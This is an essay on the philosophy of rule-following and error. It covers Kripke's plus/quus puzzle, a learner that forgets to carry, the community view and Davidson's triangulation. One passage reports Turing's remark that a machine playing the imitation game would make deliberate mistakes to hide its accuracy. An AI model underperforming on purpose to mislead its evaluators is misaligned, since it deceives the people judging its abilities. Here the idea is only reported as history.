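# Can a single learning agent be wrong? Individual and social standards of error

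## What it means to say that a learner has made an error

An error is a performance that falls short of a standard. Wrong sums, misapplied words and missed notes are all errors, and in each case something must determine what the correct performance would have been. Philosophers of language and mind disagree about what determines it. Some hold that standards of correctness exist only among people who share a practice. Others think that a single agent can supply its own standard, or that a history of selection or design can supply one. The modern dispute began with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and much of the later literature starts from Saul Kripke's book about them, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

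Take a learner that always forgets to carry, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Asked for 19 + 19, the learner adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes the 8 and loses the 1, then adds 1 and 1 and writes a 2 in front. Its answer is 28. Most people would say that this learner adds badly. But its answers are not random, and a short formula captures them. For two-digit numbers with tens digits a and c and units digits b and d, the learner's answers fit the function

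f(10a + b, 10c + d) = 10(a + c) + the last digit of (b + d).

The value of f for 19 and 19 is 28. The function agrees with addition whenever the units digits add up to nine or less, which is true for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so nobody would notice anything odd about a sum like 12 + 13.

The same pages of work can therefore be described in two ways. Either the learner is trying to add and keeps getting it wrong, or it is computing f and has never made a mistake. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) called such functions "bent" and named one of them "skaddition". The bent description is hard to believe, but it is not easy to say what makes it false. The learner's behaviour does not rule it out, since f fits the behaviour better than addition does. The learner's tendency to go on in the same way does not rule it out either, which is one of the main problems for theories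 that explain meaning by dispositions, that is, by what an agent would do in given circumstances.

Real pupils do this. *Repair Theory*, a 1980 paper by Brown and Van Lehn, drew on two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, which researchers had used to analyse the work of thousands of students. The analysis produced a large catalogue of "bugs" in place-value subtraction, which are systematic errors defined precisely enough that each yields its own answer to a new problem. This precision makes the bent description plausible, because a pupil with a bug is following a definite procedure, and often following it well. Teachers still mark the answers wrong, because the pupil is in a class where everyone is supposed to be learning subtraction. The philosophical question is whether the class, the pupil's own aims or something else entitles them to do so.

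### The three parts of a charge of error

To say that a learner got 19 + 19 wrong, we have to state what the learner did, what would have been correct, and what connects the two. The performance is the answer 28, and the standard of correctness is addition, which gives 38. The connection is whatever makes addition the standard for this learner, so that missing 38 is the learner's own error and not just a result that somebody dislikes. A random number generator that prints 28 has made no error, even if a gambler needed 38.

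The binding is easy to overlook because people take it for granted with human pupils. Fix gives an example in *The Error Condition*. Given the numbers 36 and 18, someone who is adding should get 54 and someone who is dividing should get 2. Each answer is right for one activity and wrong for the other, so judging whether someone has made a mistake requires knowing which activity they were engaged in. The difficulty with the forgetful learner is that the two possible activities, adding and computing f, look exactly alike.

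Hardly anyone denies that meaningful words have correct and incorrect applications, and Blackburn thought that no philosopher seriously could. Philosophers do disagree about whether meaning also obliges speakers not to apply words incorrectly. Daniel Whiting has defended the view that it does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many more critics of the idea that meaning is normative, along with a few authors who look for a middle ground. On Blackburn's more modest, conditional view, someone who used a plus sign yesterday should say today that 57 + 68 is 125 *if* they mean to be faithful to yesterday's principle, but they are free to give the sign a new use. On this reading, a learner that gives a different answer has made an error if it had taken up addition in the first place, but not otherwise. This is enough for the question of who or what supplies the standard, and it does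 not require the learner to have a duty to add.

The subject of a norm must also be able to violate it. Fix explains this by contrast with descriptions. If fruit falls faster than some formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation is false, but a driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 breaks American traffic law without making it false. Similarly, the answer 28 refutes "it gives the sum" if that sentence describes how the learner behaves, but if the sentence states a norm, the learner is at fault. Every theory of error therefore needs a standard that is not simply read off from whatever the learner does, because the learner could not violate such a standard. If f were just a summary of the learner's answers, a sudden 38 tomorrow would require a new summary, and the learner would be right again.

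Fix discusses several readings of the "can" in "can violate", which Douglas Lavin distinguished in a 2004 paper. On the weakest, some possible agent must be able to break the principle. On the two stronger readings, this very agent must be able to break it. The milder of the two allows the violation to happen for any reason, while the stricter requires that it could come from a fault in the agent's practical thinking and not just from a false belief. If an agent must itself be capable of error, then a being that could never make a mistake in addition would not be subject to the rules of addition, and it would be odd to praise it for getting sums right. Lavin rejected the strictest reading because it rules out perfect rationality, and Fix argues that the same objection applies to the milder of the two strong readings.

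Fix's own proposal is that error is the imperfect exercise of a capacity rather than a separate activity alongside the correct one. The forgetful learner exercises the power to add, but badly, and needs no special power of dropping carries. The proposal is natural, but it helps only if we already know that the learner is exercising the power to add, which the bent description denies. Fix also restricts capacities to living things, which implies that an adding machine makes no errors of its own. Philosophers who explain norms through design would reject this restriction.

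### Following a rule, and seeming to

The learner answers 25 to 12 + 13, as addition requires, but may not have been following the rule for addition. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, illustrates this with the long escalators of the London Underground, where the rule is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Londoners know the rule from the signs. Many tourists cannot read the signs but still stand on the right, so they act in accord with the rule without following it. In Kusch's account, someone following a rule must at some level know both what they are doing and what they are supposed to be doing. They need not have the rule in mind at the time, since a baseball player who stopped to think of the rules while chasing a ball would play badly.

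Conversely, a person can follow a rule without acting in accord with it. Someone who means to add but slips is following the rule for addition and failing to accord with it, which is what we ordinarily mean by a miscalculation. A person may also be bound by a rule without following it. Commuters will hold a tourist to the rule against blocking the left side of the escalator, even if the tourist has never heard of it. Are they pointing out the tourist's mistake, or only enforcing their own custom? Much of the argument about machines depends on a similar question.

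Each time the learner reaches 28, the answer seems right to it, and checking by the same method will give 28 again. For 28 to be an error, there must be a difference between seeming right to the learner and being right. Kusch treats this difference as one of the two marks of anything normative. The other is the difference between correct and incorrect. Wittgenstein's best-known illustration is a diarist who writes down a sign whenever a certain private sensation returns. The diarist has only an impression that today's sensation is the same as the earlier one. Wittgenstein wrote of this case, "I have no criterion of correctness" (reproduced in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). He concluded that if whatever seems right is right, there is no point in talking about being right.

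A learner's conviction is no better evidence that it is following any rule. Blackburn imagines a lunatic who covers sheets of paper with symbols, believing that they are sums. To the lunatic, this may feel just like calculating. The forgetful learner is better off, because its answers at least fit a definite function, but its confidence does not make them fit and would be the same if they fitted no function.

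### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle sharpens the question of binding. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives it in a compact form. Suppose that someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and now meets 68 + 57 for the first time. They answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because in the past this person did not mean addition by the plus sign. They meant another function, which Kripke called quus. With the symbol ⊕ for quus, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition as follows:

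x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Both functions give the same answer for every sum the person has ever done, such as 38 for 19 and 19. So the person's past answers do not show that they meant plus. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and he asked what that fact could be. He also asked how that fact could justify the answer 125 and not merely cause it.

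According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 125 is correct in one sense because it is the sum of 68 and 57. It is correct in a second, "meta-linguistic" sense only if the plus sign, as this person uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic accepts that the answer is correct in the first sense but questions whether it is correct in the second. Of the three parts of a charge of error, the performance and both candidate standards are clear, but whatever binds the person to one of those standards is missing.

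Strictly, the example shows that finite past behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Any function that keeps the answers already given fits the record, whatever values it gives for the sums not yet done. The point also applies to words. Verheggen repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there. If a speaker has never been to the Eiffel Tower, their past use of the word "table" fits both the meaning table and the meaning tabair.

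Kripke's sceptic needs more than this example to conclude that nobody means anything. He also rejects, in turn, other facts that might settle the matter: dispositions, the workings of a machine, the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a special feeling of meaning "plus", and a basic mental state that cannot be analysed further. The sceptic argues that an explicit instruction, learned by heart, would not settle it either, because its words are open to bent readings too. A learner who had memorised "always carry the one" might have understood "always" to stop at 57. Each rejection can be disputed, and Kripke himself called the sceptical conclusion "insane and intolerable". He then offered an answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that appeals to the speaker's community.

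The forgetful learner makes the problem harder in one respect. Past behaviour fits plus and quus equally well, but it fits f better than addition, because the learner has already done sums on which the two differ and gave the value of f every time. If an agent were bound to whichever standard best fit its past behaviour, the learner would be bound to f rather than addition. So anyone who wants to call 28 an error needs something that can bind the learner to addition despite what it actually does.

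This problem is different from the old doubt about induction, which is whether past cases give any reason to expect the same in future ones. Someone who has watched the learner for a week can confidently predict that it will answer 28 next time, and can wait to see if the prediction is right. Waiting does not settle whether the answer is an error. Suppose the person in Kripke's example says 125 to every new sum of 68 and 57. Each answer is correct if the person is adding and mistaken if they are quadding. Kripke's sceptic even grants perfect memory and complete access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts amounts to meaning plus. So Blackburn, like most commentators, takes the puzzle to be about what the facts are and not about how anyone could know them.

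Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which talk of what the person knows is only a dramatic device. Hannah Ginsborg, in the volume that Verheggen edited, argues that the problem does start with knowledge. On her reading, the sceptic challenges the person's confidence that 125 conforms to earlier uses of the sign, and someone who cannot answer that challenge does not understand the sign and so means nothing by it. Even then, the sceptic doubts whether an answer is correct, not which answer will come next, so this doubt remains distinct from the doubt about induction.

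### What other people might be needed for

The claim that error depends on other people can mean at least three things: that without others nothing would make the learner's answer wrong, that without others nobody would discover the error, or that the learner could not have acquired the skill without teachers. People confuse these claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Detection is the least contentious. The forgetful learner, who checks its sums by the method that produced them, may need somebody else to notice a mistake. But a sum can be wrong even if nobody ever sees it, and a defender of the community view has no reason to deny this, since a member of a community can add badly when alone. As for learning, children do pick up arithmetic and language from other people. Kusch quotes the philosopher Leslie Stevenson, for whom all the evidence suggests that a human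 being isolated from birth who can nonetheless speak is a psychological impossibility. Even if Stevenson is right, that is a fact about how human beings develop, and it does not settle whether a being that acquired its skills in some other way could get a sum wrong. The community thesis holds that standards of correctness exist only within communities, and one version requires an agent to have belonged to a group at some time in the past. That version makes past membership part of what it is to follow a rule, which findings about how children learn could not establish on their own.

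Philosophers dispute only the claim about existence. Kusch points out that all sides agree an agent who existed for a single instant could not follow a rule, so some sort of plurality is needed. They disagree about whether this requires different individuals or whether one individual at different times is enough. If a learner can correct on Tuesday what it did on Monday, perhaps it needs no one else. But the diarist's case suggests that Tuesday's judgment may be just another one that seems right to the learner.

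Testing the claim requires an agent with no community, not just one who is alone. Kusch, following earlier writers, separates physical from social isolation. People out of contact with others are physically isolated, but they remain part of a social world because they still anticipate blame and reward, make plans that involve other people and have feelings towards them. A child raised by wolves would be isolated in both ways until its capture. Robinson Crusoe's case is less clear. He grew up among people and was shipwrecked as an adult, so his twenty-six solitary years could count either as a very long gap between meetings or as too long to be a gap at all. His arithmetic on the island proves little about the community thesis, because he brought it with him from England. A more telling case would be a social isolate, an agent that had never taken part in any community, who worked out a way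 of counting and later miscounted. The two sides disagree about whether that description makes sense.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The same questions arise for machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, and thought it confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs something false, such as the equation 0 = 1. A machine that draws general conclusions from limited experience should be expected to make errors of conclusion occasionally, even when every part is working. The belief that machines never err comes from thinking of abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that by definition cannot break down.

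A mechanical version of the forgetful learner can give a false answer even when it is working as designed. If the engineers installed a carrying mechanism and it jammed, the answer 28 results from an error of functioning. If they deliberately built the machine without one, there is no error of functioning. But it may still print "19 + 19 = 28", and anyone who reads that in the ordinary way will say it is false.

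Turing's paper also contains a missed carry. In a sample of the imitation game, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and dropping the carry into the hundreds column gives exactly the answer in the paper. Turing later remarks that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately so that its accuracy did not give it away. If such a machine answered 105621, whether it had made an error would depend on the standard it was held to, since the answer is false in arithmetic but a good move in the game.

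Turing added that errors of conclusion "can only arise when some meaning is attached to the output signals". He did not say who has to attach it, or how. This hardly mattered for his purposes, since the machine's engineers and the people reading its output would all take "+" to mean plus. After Kripke, the omission looks more serious. If the "+" in the printout stands for f, then "19 + 19 = 28" is true and the machine has made no error of conclusion. The machine's physical makeup may not settle which reading is correct either, because a badly built adder and a device built to compute f could be physically identical. Something has to determine what the output means and what the machine was supposed to do, and the same is true for the learner.

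### Four positions

The main positions differ over what could make 28 an error. On the community view, the learner can get a sum wrong only as a participant in a group whose members follow the rule for addition. This view comes in several strengths, and Kusch defends the strongest. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the necessary contrast between right and wrong can arise between just two agents who respond to each other and to the same object, an arrangement he called triangulation. Individualists hold that the learner can supply the standard for itself. Blackburn, for instance, suggested that it could do so through the answers it would keep after looking into them. Those who explain norms through functions hold that 28 is an error if selection, learning, design or use has given the learner, or some part of it, the function of producing sums.

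## The view that error requires a community

The best-known argument for the community view is in the third chapter of Kripke's book, where he offers a "sceptical solution" to the puzzle about plus and quus. He presented both as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and endorsed neither, as Miller points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*. Martin Kusch and the sociologist David Bloor have defended a stronger version of the view, and Meredith Williams has argued for it from the way people learn.

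### Kripke's sceptical solution

The argument starts from the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about an individual settles which rule they are following. The sceptic reaches it by rejecting each candidate fact, such as the person's dispositions to give certain answers. Meaning addition settles the right answer for every pair of numbers, however large, but a finite brain has no disposition to answer when the numbers are too long for it to take in. Boghossian (1989) also explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that a disposition implies at most that a person will give a certain answer, whereas meaning addition bears on which answer they should give. If every other candidate fails too, there is no fact that makes it true that someone means addition.

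Kripke distinguished a straight solution, which finds the missing fact, from a sceptical solution, which concedes that there is no such fact and argues that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed one. He modelled the sceptical solution on David Hume, who conceded that nobody observes a necessary connection between a cause and its effect, and then explained what people are doing when they talk about causes.

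The sceptical solution therefore asks when people are entitled to assert "Jones means addition by '+'" and why asserting it is useful, rather than what would make it true. We are entitled to assert it when Jones's answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and when his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure that we share. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would count heavily against him. The assertion is useful because people depend on one another's sums. Someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do, and Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, adds that we should be careful about lending money to anyone who means quaddition.

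The last step applies this account to someone who has always been alone. Miller reconstructs this step by asking when people could assert each of four sentences about Jones.

| Sentence | If Jones has always been alone | If Jones belongs to a community |
|---|---|---|
| "Jones means addition by '+'" | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on | Jones tends to give the answers that the community gives when it is confident |
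| "It seems to Jones that he means addition by '+'" | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on |
| "125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | The community is confidently inclined to answer 125 |
| "It seems to Jones that 125 is the correct answer" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 |

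For the solitary Jones, the conditions for being right and seeming right are the same, so nobody could ever have grounds to say that an answer seemed right to him but was wrong. In a community the conditions differ, and the people around Jones have such grounds whenever his inclinations clash with theirs.

Kripke explicitly rejected the claim that the sum of 68 and 57 is whatever most people would say it is, although the community view is easy to misread as that claim. The claim would be a straight solution, with the dispositions of a whole community in place of one person's, and the sceptic could ask what makes it true that the community means plus and not quus. Miller argues that both Davidson and Verheggen misread Kripke in roughly this way. On the sceptical solution, no deeper fact about meaning explains why people agree in their sums. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,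 Kripke's Wittgenstein sees this agreement as a brute empirical fact.

The forgetful learner does quite well on Kripke's test. It agrees with everyone else about the simplest sums and more than half of the two-digit ones, and its wrong answers come from a familiar procedure with one step missing. Its classmates can therefore say that it means addition and has made a mistake, even though no fact about the learner makes this description correct.

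Barry Stroud objected that agreement with the community is too general a ground for saying anything specific about what Jones means. Jones uses both the plus sign and the times sign as we do, so agreement alone doesn't explain why we should say that he means addition by the plus sign rather than multiplication. Miller replies with a more detailed condition, on which we can say that Jones means addition by "+" if he answers as the community does when it is disposed to say "'+' means addition". Jones must then answer 125 to 68 + 57, whereas to count as meaning multiplication he would have to answer 3,876. Similarly, we can say that he means quaddition if he answers as we would if we were disposed to say "'+' means quaddition".

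This repair makes it harder to justify the verdict that the learner is wrong. The learner answers exactly as a community would if it used "+" for f, the function that drops the carry, so its classmates could equally say that it means f and that 28 is correct. Its answers fit this description better, and the only remaining reason to say that it means addition is that saying so is useful. The description "it is adding badly" is useful to a teacher, who can use it to work out what to correct, but someone who only wanted to predict the learner's answers would do better with f. On Miller's version, then, whether the learner has made an error seems to depend partly on other people's purposes.

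### Taking Crusoe into the community

Kripke denied that an individual "considered in isolation" can follow a rule, whether or not the individual is physically alone. This does not rule out a castaway following rules. Kripke wrote that if we think of Robinson Crusoe as following them, we are "taking him into our community" and applying our own criteria to him. *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language* (Humphrey, 1996) argues that many critics have missed this distinction between being considered in isolation and being physically alone, partly because of the way Kripke wrote.

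On Hume's account, someone who looks only at a single pair of events has no grounds for calling one the cause of the other. They must see the two events as belonging to kinds that regularly go together, which they can do without moving the events. Similarly, we can take Crusoe into our community without rescuing him, by comparing his answers with ours. Anyone who passes our tests counts as a rule-follower. Even a learner who had grown up alone could then be wrong about 19 + 19, provided we were prepared to treat it as one of us.

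Kusch considers this incoherent. When people want to know whether someone in their community is following a particular rule, they talk to them, and Kusch thinks the central criterion is whether the person can explain what they are doing. Crusoe cannot meet that criterion unless somebody talks to him. If we only watch him from a distance and sort his actions into right and wrong, Kusch argues, we have shown only that he acts in accord with one of our rules, like the tourists who happen to stand on the right of the escalator. This objection is strong if explanation is the central criterion. But teachers mark the sums of small children who cannot explain how they got their answers, so our actual tests may be less demanding than Kusch supposes.

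Boghossian's objections are more damaging, because he grants Kripke everything up to this point and denies that a community thesis follows. The sceptical solution offers no account of what makes ascriptions of meaning true, so it can only describe the conditions under which people in fact make them. If those conditions mention a community, this shows that *our* language is not solitary, but not that a solitary language is impossible.

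Boghossian also doubts that the conditions have to mention a community. He proposes that we may say Jones means addition as long as Jones has answered most questions so far with the sum. This condition mentions only Jones and arithmetic, and the sceptic never disputed the facts of arithmetic. Kripke cannot object that the condition takes the meaning of "sum" for granted, because he defended his own description of our practice by saying that he had to give it in our language, and Boghossian can say the same. The forgetful learner also meets this condition, though only just, and so counts as meaning addition, which makes 28 wrong because it is not the sum.

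Ahmed (2024), in *Considered in Isolation*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He reads Kripke as treating meaning as a useful fiction, and argues that the fiction can be just as useful when people apply it to an individual considered in isolation. Kripke's argument explains how a community makes error possible, but these objections suggest it does not show that only a community could make it possible.

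### How much community?

Kripke's position is one of several that philosophers have called communitarian. In *Normativity and Community*, Kusch arranges them on a scale, extending a classification by Colin McGinn.

| Thesis | What it takes to follow a rule | Could Crusoe, shipwrecked as an adult? | Could someone isolated from birth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongest) | Being a current member of a group whose other members follow the very same rule | Only if his years alone count as an interval in his membership | No |
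| B (strong) | Being a current member of a group whose other members follow some rule or other | Only if his years alone count as an interval in his membership | No |
| C (past-tense) | Having at some time been a member of a group that followed this rule or another | Yes | No |
| D (moderate) | Being judged by an existing group to behave, in part, as its members do when they follow the same rule | Yes, if a group so judges | Yes, if a group so judges |
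| E (weak) | There being an imaginable community whose members follow the rule | Yes | Yes |
| F (weakest) | Being judged by an existing group to behave, in some respects, as its members do when they follow some rule or other | Yes, if a group so judges | Yes, if a group so judges |

Kusch and Bloor hold thesis A. Most communitarians hold thesis C, including Williams and Wittgenstein's former student Norman Malcolm. Kusch ascribes thesis D to Kripke because of the remark about Crusoe. He ascribes thesis E to Christopher Peacocke, who once wrote that a permanently isolated islander could count as following a rule by reacting as the members of some conceivable community would. Kusch ascribes thesis F to individualists such as Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker.

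That label does not suit Baker and Hacker very well. Thesis F still makes rule-following depend on what an existing group judges, but they wrote that when we judge that Crusoe is following his own rules, our judgment is quite independent of how most English speakers would react. In their view, the rule is visible in what Crusoe does, and observers only recognise it.

Baker and Hacker also objected that a merely conceivable community places no restriction on anything, and the case of the forgetful learner supports their objection. We can easily imagine a community in which everyone drops the carry. By Peacocke's test, the learner could be following that community's rule perfectly or following ours badly, and the test gives us no reason to prefer either description.

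Theses A, B and C have the opposite limitation. They state what a learner needs in order to follow any rule, but they don't determine which rule it is following. A pupil in an ordinary school satisfies all three, so the theses allow 28 to be an error without implying that it is one. For 28 to be an error, something about the group must bind the pupil to addition in particular.

Kusch's account of social rules partly supplies it. He accepts an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who built on the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. In a group with a social rule, the members regularly act in a certain way in certain circumstances and treat departures from it as faults. They criticise those who depart and put pressure on those who threaten to, using words like "ought" and "wrong". They also feel bound by the pattern and believe that each member has a claim on the others to conform. A class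 learning addition fits this description fairly well. Its members expect one another to carry, and when someone writes 28, they hold the pupil to something they think every member owes the rest, rather than just registering a disappointing result.

### Why Kusch and Bloor require the very same rule

Most communitarians would accept that the pupil could go on doing arithmetic alone on a desert island. Kusch would not. His argument starts with an example in which he and his wife adopt the rule that they go running in the morning. When they adopt it, they have not thought about visiting relatives, illness, hangovers or Olympic broadcasts from Australia, and as each of these comes up they must decide whether the rule requires a run. Their decisions give the rule content it did not have at first. Kusch concludes that there is no sharp line between applying a rule and stipulating what it requires.

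Suppose that Kusch makes these decisions alone. One morning he has a hangover, stays in bed and counts himself as having kept the rule. In Kusch's view, the rule then has an exception for hangovers, at least for the moment, because his decision alone determines what the rule requires. Whatever he counts as correct is correct, so there is no difference between being right and seeming right to himself. Other people change this because he has only limited control over them. His family may browbeat him, surprise him with an argument or refuse to back down. His past self cannot resist him in these ways, which is why Kusch denies that a person's successive selves could take the place of a community.

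The example also shows why Kusch thinks that sharing other rules with people, or having shared this one in the past, is not enough. His family may have a rule of going out to dinner on Sundays and may correct one another about it. This creates a difference between seeming right and being right about Sunday dinners, but not about the morning run. For Kusch, a group must be able to resist him now over the rule in question.

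A puzzle with a definite solution looks like a counterexample to the view that error requires a community. Someone working alone on a Rubik's cube may see three faces of a single colour each, think the puzzle is solved, then turn the cube and find that it is not. Kusch replies that this case is no different from the run, because the solver still has to decide whether to aim for plain faces or a pattern, whether to limit moves or time, and whether to allow looking up advice.

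This reply is less convincing than the original example. The rule about running was vague, and the couple plausibly settled its content as they went along. But a person who has already decided to aim for plain faces, with no limit on moves, seems to have left nothing open that would make a mixed face count as plain. Even less is open in addition, since the usual definition fixes the sum of any two whole numbers. Kusch would need to claim that earlier decisions and definitions never fix what counts as following them in order to insist that the learner still had to decide whether to carry. The sceptic makes the same claim about quus, so Kusch's argument for the strongest thesis seems to assume much of the sceptical argument.

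Bloor, in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997), treats a rule as a social institution. Metal discs are money because people treat them as money, and there is no further fact about the metal for people to get right. In the same way, on Bloor's account, a rule exists in how people invoke it, teach it and hold each other to it. He adds that right and wrong are "actors' categories", ideas that rule-followers apply to themselves and each other. A norm therefore cannot be something only an outside observer knows about, and Bloor objects on this ground to theories that derive norms from evolutionary history. The forgetful learner could meet this condition without knowing that 28 is wrong, as long as it understands that a sum can come out wrong.

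### The beginner and the teacher

Williams's account of learning explains where a learner gets that understanding. A child just starting arithmetic does not yet follow its rules. When the teacher says "two and two", the child says "four", perhaps with no more understanding than it needs to repeat a rhyme. The teacher still treats the sound as a correct answer. According to Williams, the teacher is entitled to do this because he or she has already mastered the practice and supplies the background that the child lacks: what the question is, what else would have answered it, and what follows from the answer. The child's early responses count as right or wrong only against this background. As training goes on, the child takes over more of the background and eventually can correct others.

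This claim is about what makes a beginner's response an answer at all, so it goes further than the observation that children happen to need teachers. It also offers a solution to the puzzle of how someone can be subject to a standard before they can grasp it. The forgetful learner may have no idea why the 1 matters, but on Williams's account, 28 can still be a wrong answer to an addition problem, because the lesson is about addition and the teacher knows what the 1 is for.

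The same background determines what counts as a correction. Suppose that the learner writes 28, rubs it out and writes 38. It may have noticed a mistake, or it may have switched from f to another function. In a 1991 passage that Kusch quotes, Williams raised this kind of doubt about a lifelong castaway who rubs out a mark on a wall, and argued that nothing in the castaway's world could resolve it. In a classroom, it is usually clear that the pupil is correcting a mistake, because everyone there already takes 38 to be the answer the pupil was supposed to reach.

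A teacher could also treat a parrot's "four" as the answer to a sum, but the parrot would not be making an error in arithmetic if it squawked "five". So the teacher's practice is not sufficient by itself. The beginner must also be on the way to taking part. Kusch states that rules are things people can deliberately violate, so conditioned behaviour is not rule-following. A parrot would presumably fail this condition, and a child in its first week of school may fail it too. Williams's account explains well how adults can assess such a child, but it is less clear when the errors become the child's own rather than responses that adults mark wrong on its behalf.

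### Does the sceptical solution undermine itself?

Kripke's solution explains when ascriptions of meaning are justified and why they are useful. Many critics think it cannot do even this without assuming the kind of fact it rejects. Wright (1984) already doubted whether the solution was coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a general form of this objection, drawing on Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller, and applies it to two ways of doing without facts about meaning.

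One option is to hold that every ascription of meaning is false but that many are worth making. J. L. Mackie took a similar view of moral judgments, which he thought were false but helped people to cooperate. People would then follow a norm of saying "Jones means addition" only when Jones's answers agree with theirs. But if every statement that someone complies with a rule is false, then no one complies with this norm. The explanation of why the practice is useful therefore fails, because it assumes that people do comply.

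The alternative view is that ascriptions of meaning do not state facts at all. Saying that Jones means addition would be a way of welcoming him among the people whose sums we trust, something like shaking his hand. This is the standard reading of Kripke's solution. But any sentence that has a function can be used properly or improperly, so something must fix which uses are proper. In the encyclopedia's example, Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" Ordinarily this use is proper if Glenn plans to write a fugue. A sceptic can invent a condition that is the same until a certain date and from then on requires a plan to write a novel. If no fact about Jones or his community excludes quus, then no fact about Glenn or his community excludes the invented condition, and the sceptic can make the same argument about the sentence "Jones means addition by '+'".

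Hattiangadi makes the point by comparison with ethics. Expressivists explain a moral claim by the state of mind it expresses, not by a moral fact, but their explanation relies on that state of mind having content. An expressivist about content has nothing comparable to rely on. Allan Gibbard, who defends an expressivist account of meaning, has replied that the property that meaning consists in may still have a naturalistic explanation, even if the claim that meaning consists in that property is normative.

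Miller defends Kripke's solution against several other objections but regards a version of this one as the most pressing. Expressivists about ethics may hope to construct moral truth from a prior standard of correctness, such as what an admirable moral sensibility would approve. On Miller's interpretation, the sceptical solution has no such standard to start from, because the conditions for asserting a sentence are simply those in which people are disposed to utter it. The solution therefore has to make correctness "out of nothing".

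In the classroom, the defender of the sceptical solution must say whether the learner's many right answers justify the teacher in saying that the learner means addition, or only prompt the teacher to say so. If they justify it, the teacher's own assertion is subject to a standard that the solution has not explained. If they only prompt it, the solution describes how teachers behave but no longer distinguishes marking an answer wrong from merely disliking it.

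George Wilson avoids this choice by keeping facts about meaning. He separates two conclusions that the sceptic runs together. The basic conclusion is that no fact of the kind the sceptic sought constitutes meaning something by a word. The radical conclusion is that nobody means anything. Wilson argues that the radical conclusion follows from the basic one only for someone who accepts what he calls classical realism, the view that speakers must first single out a property, without using language, and then attach a word to it as its standard. He thinks the sceptic has refuted classical realism, so he accepts the basic conclusion and rejects the radical one. On his alternative, what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism* (Šumonja, 2021) also discusses this kind of reading, on which ascriptions of meaning are legitimate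 descriptions, but the facts they describe do not explain why people speak as they do.

"The learner means addition" can then be straightforwardly true, and the answer 28 can be a mistake. This is much closer to how teachers talk, and it avoids the most direct form of the charge that the view refutes itself. The encyclopedia reports two main worries: that the view may collapse into a form of subjectivism, and that the sceptic can raise the same challenge about the new facts. The second seems harder to answer.

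If the learner's own past answers determine what it means, the learner seems to mean f. If the community's past answers determine this, the sceptic can ask why those answers amount to plus rather than quus, a question Kripke thought no community-wide theory could answer.

### Which versions survive if the sceptic is wrong

If some fact about an individual does fix which rule they follow, the sceptical argument fails. Kripke would then have no reason to bring in a community, since he did so to manage without such facts. People could still take Crusoe into their community, but he would already have been following or breaking his rule. Kusch's argument for the strongest thesis would also fail, because it depends on the content of a rule staying open until somebody applies it.

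The past-tense thesis is in a better position. Its defenders argue that people can acquire the difference between seeming right and being right only by dealing with others, and that they keep it when they are alone. Neither claim depends on quus, and Williams's account of beginners gives the first some support. But the defenders still need to show that nobody could acquire the difference alone. Bloor's claim that norms exist only for those who are aware of them could also survive, but showing that this awareness has to come from a group would take a further argument. The weak thesis survives too, but only because it is so easy to imagine a community.

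If the sceptical argument succeeds and the sceptical solution fails, the community view faces a much worse problem. The argument counts against facts about a group as much as facts about one person, so 28 would not be an error in a classroom either. Communitarians who doubt Kripke's solution therefore need an answer to his sceptic as much as individualists do, and the past-tense thesis is the version of their view that could make the best use of one.

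## The view that one other person is enough

Some philosophers think that error depends on other people but doesn't require a group with a shared practice. Donald Davidson thought that two people could be enough, even if they spoke different languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Claudine Verheggen's distinction between such "interpersonalist" views and communitarian ones. Communitarians think that having a first language depends on meaning by one's words what some community means by them, while interpersonalists think it depends only on having used some of one's words to communicate with others. Robert Brandom and Philip Pettit also explain error through how individuals interact, although both give shared practices a larger role than Davidson did.

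### Davidson's triangulation argument

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argued that nothing can have a belief without having the concept of a belief. He spent the next two decades working out what it takes to have that concept. The argument below is put together from several of his papers.

1. A creature with beliefs must grasp that what it believes may be false.
2. In the simplest cases, what a belief or a word is about depends on what typically causes it.
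3. If a creature has never interacted with another, its responses do not settle which of their many causes they are about.
4. If two creatures respond to the same thing and also to each other, their responses are about the cause that they share.
5. The two creatures' responses usually go together, and when they occasionally come apart, there is room for a contrast between right and wrong.
6. The creatures can grasp this contrast for themselves only if they communicate in language.
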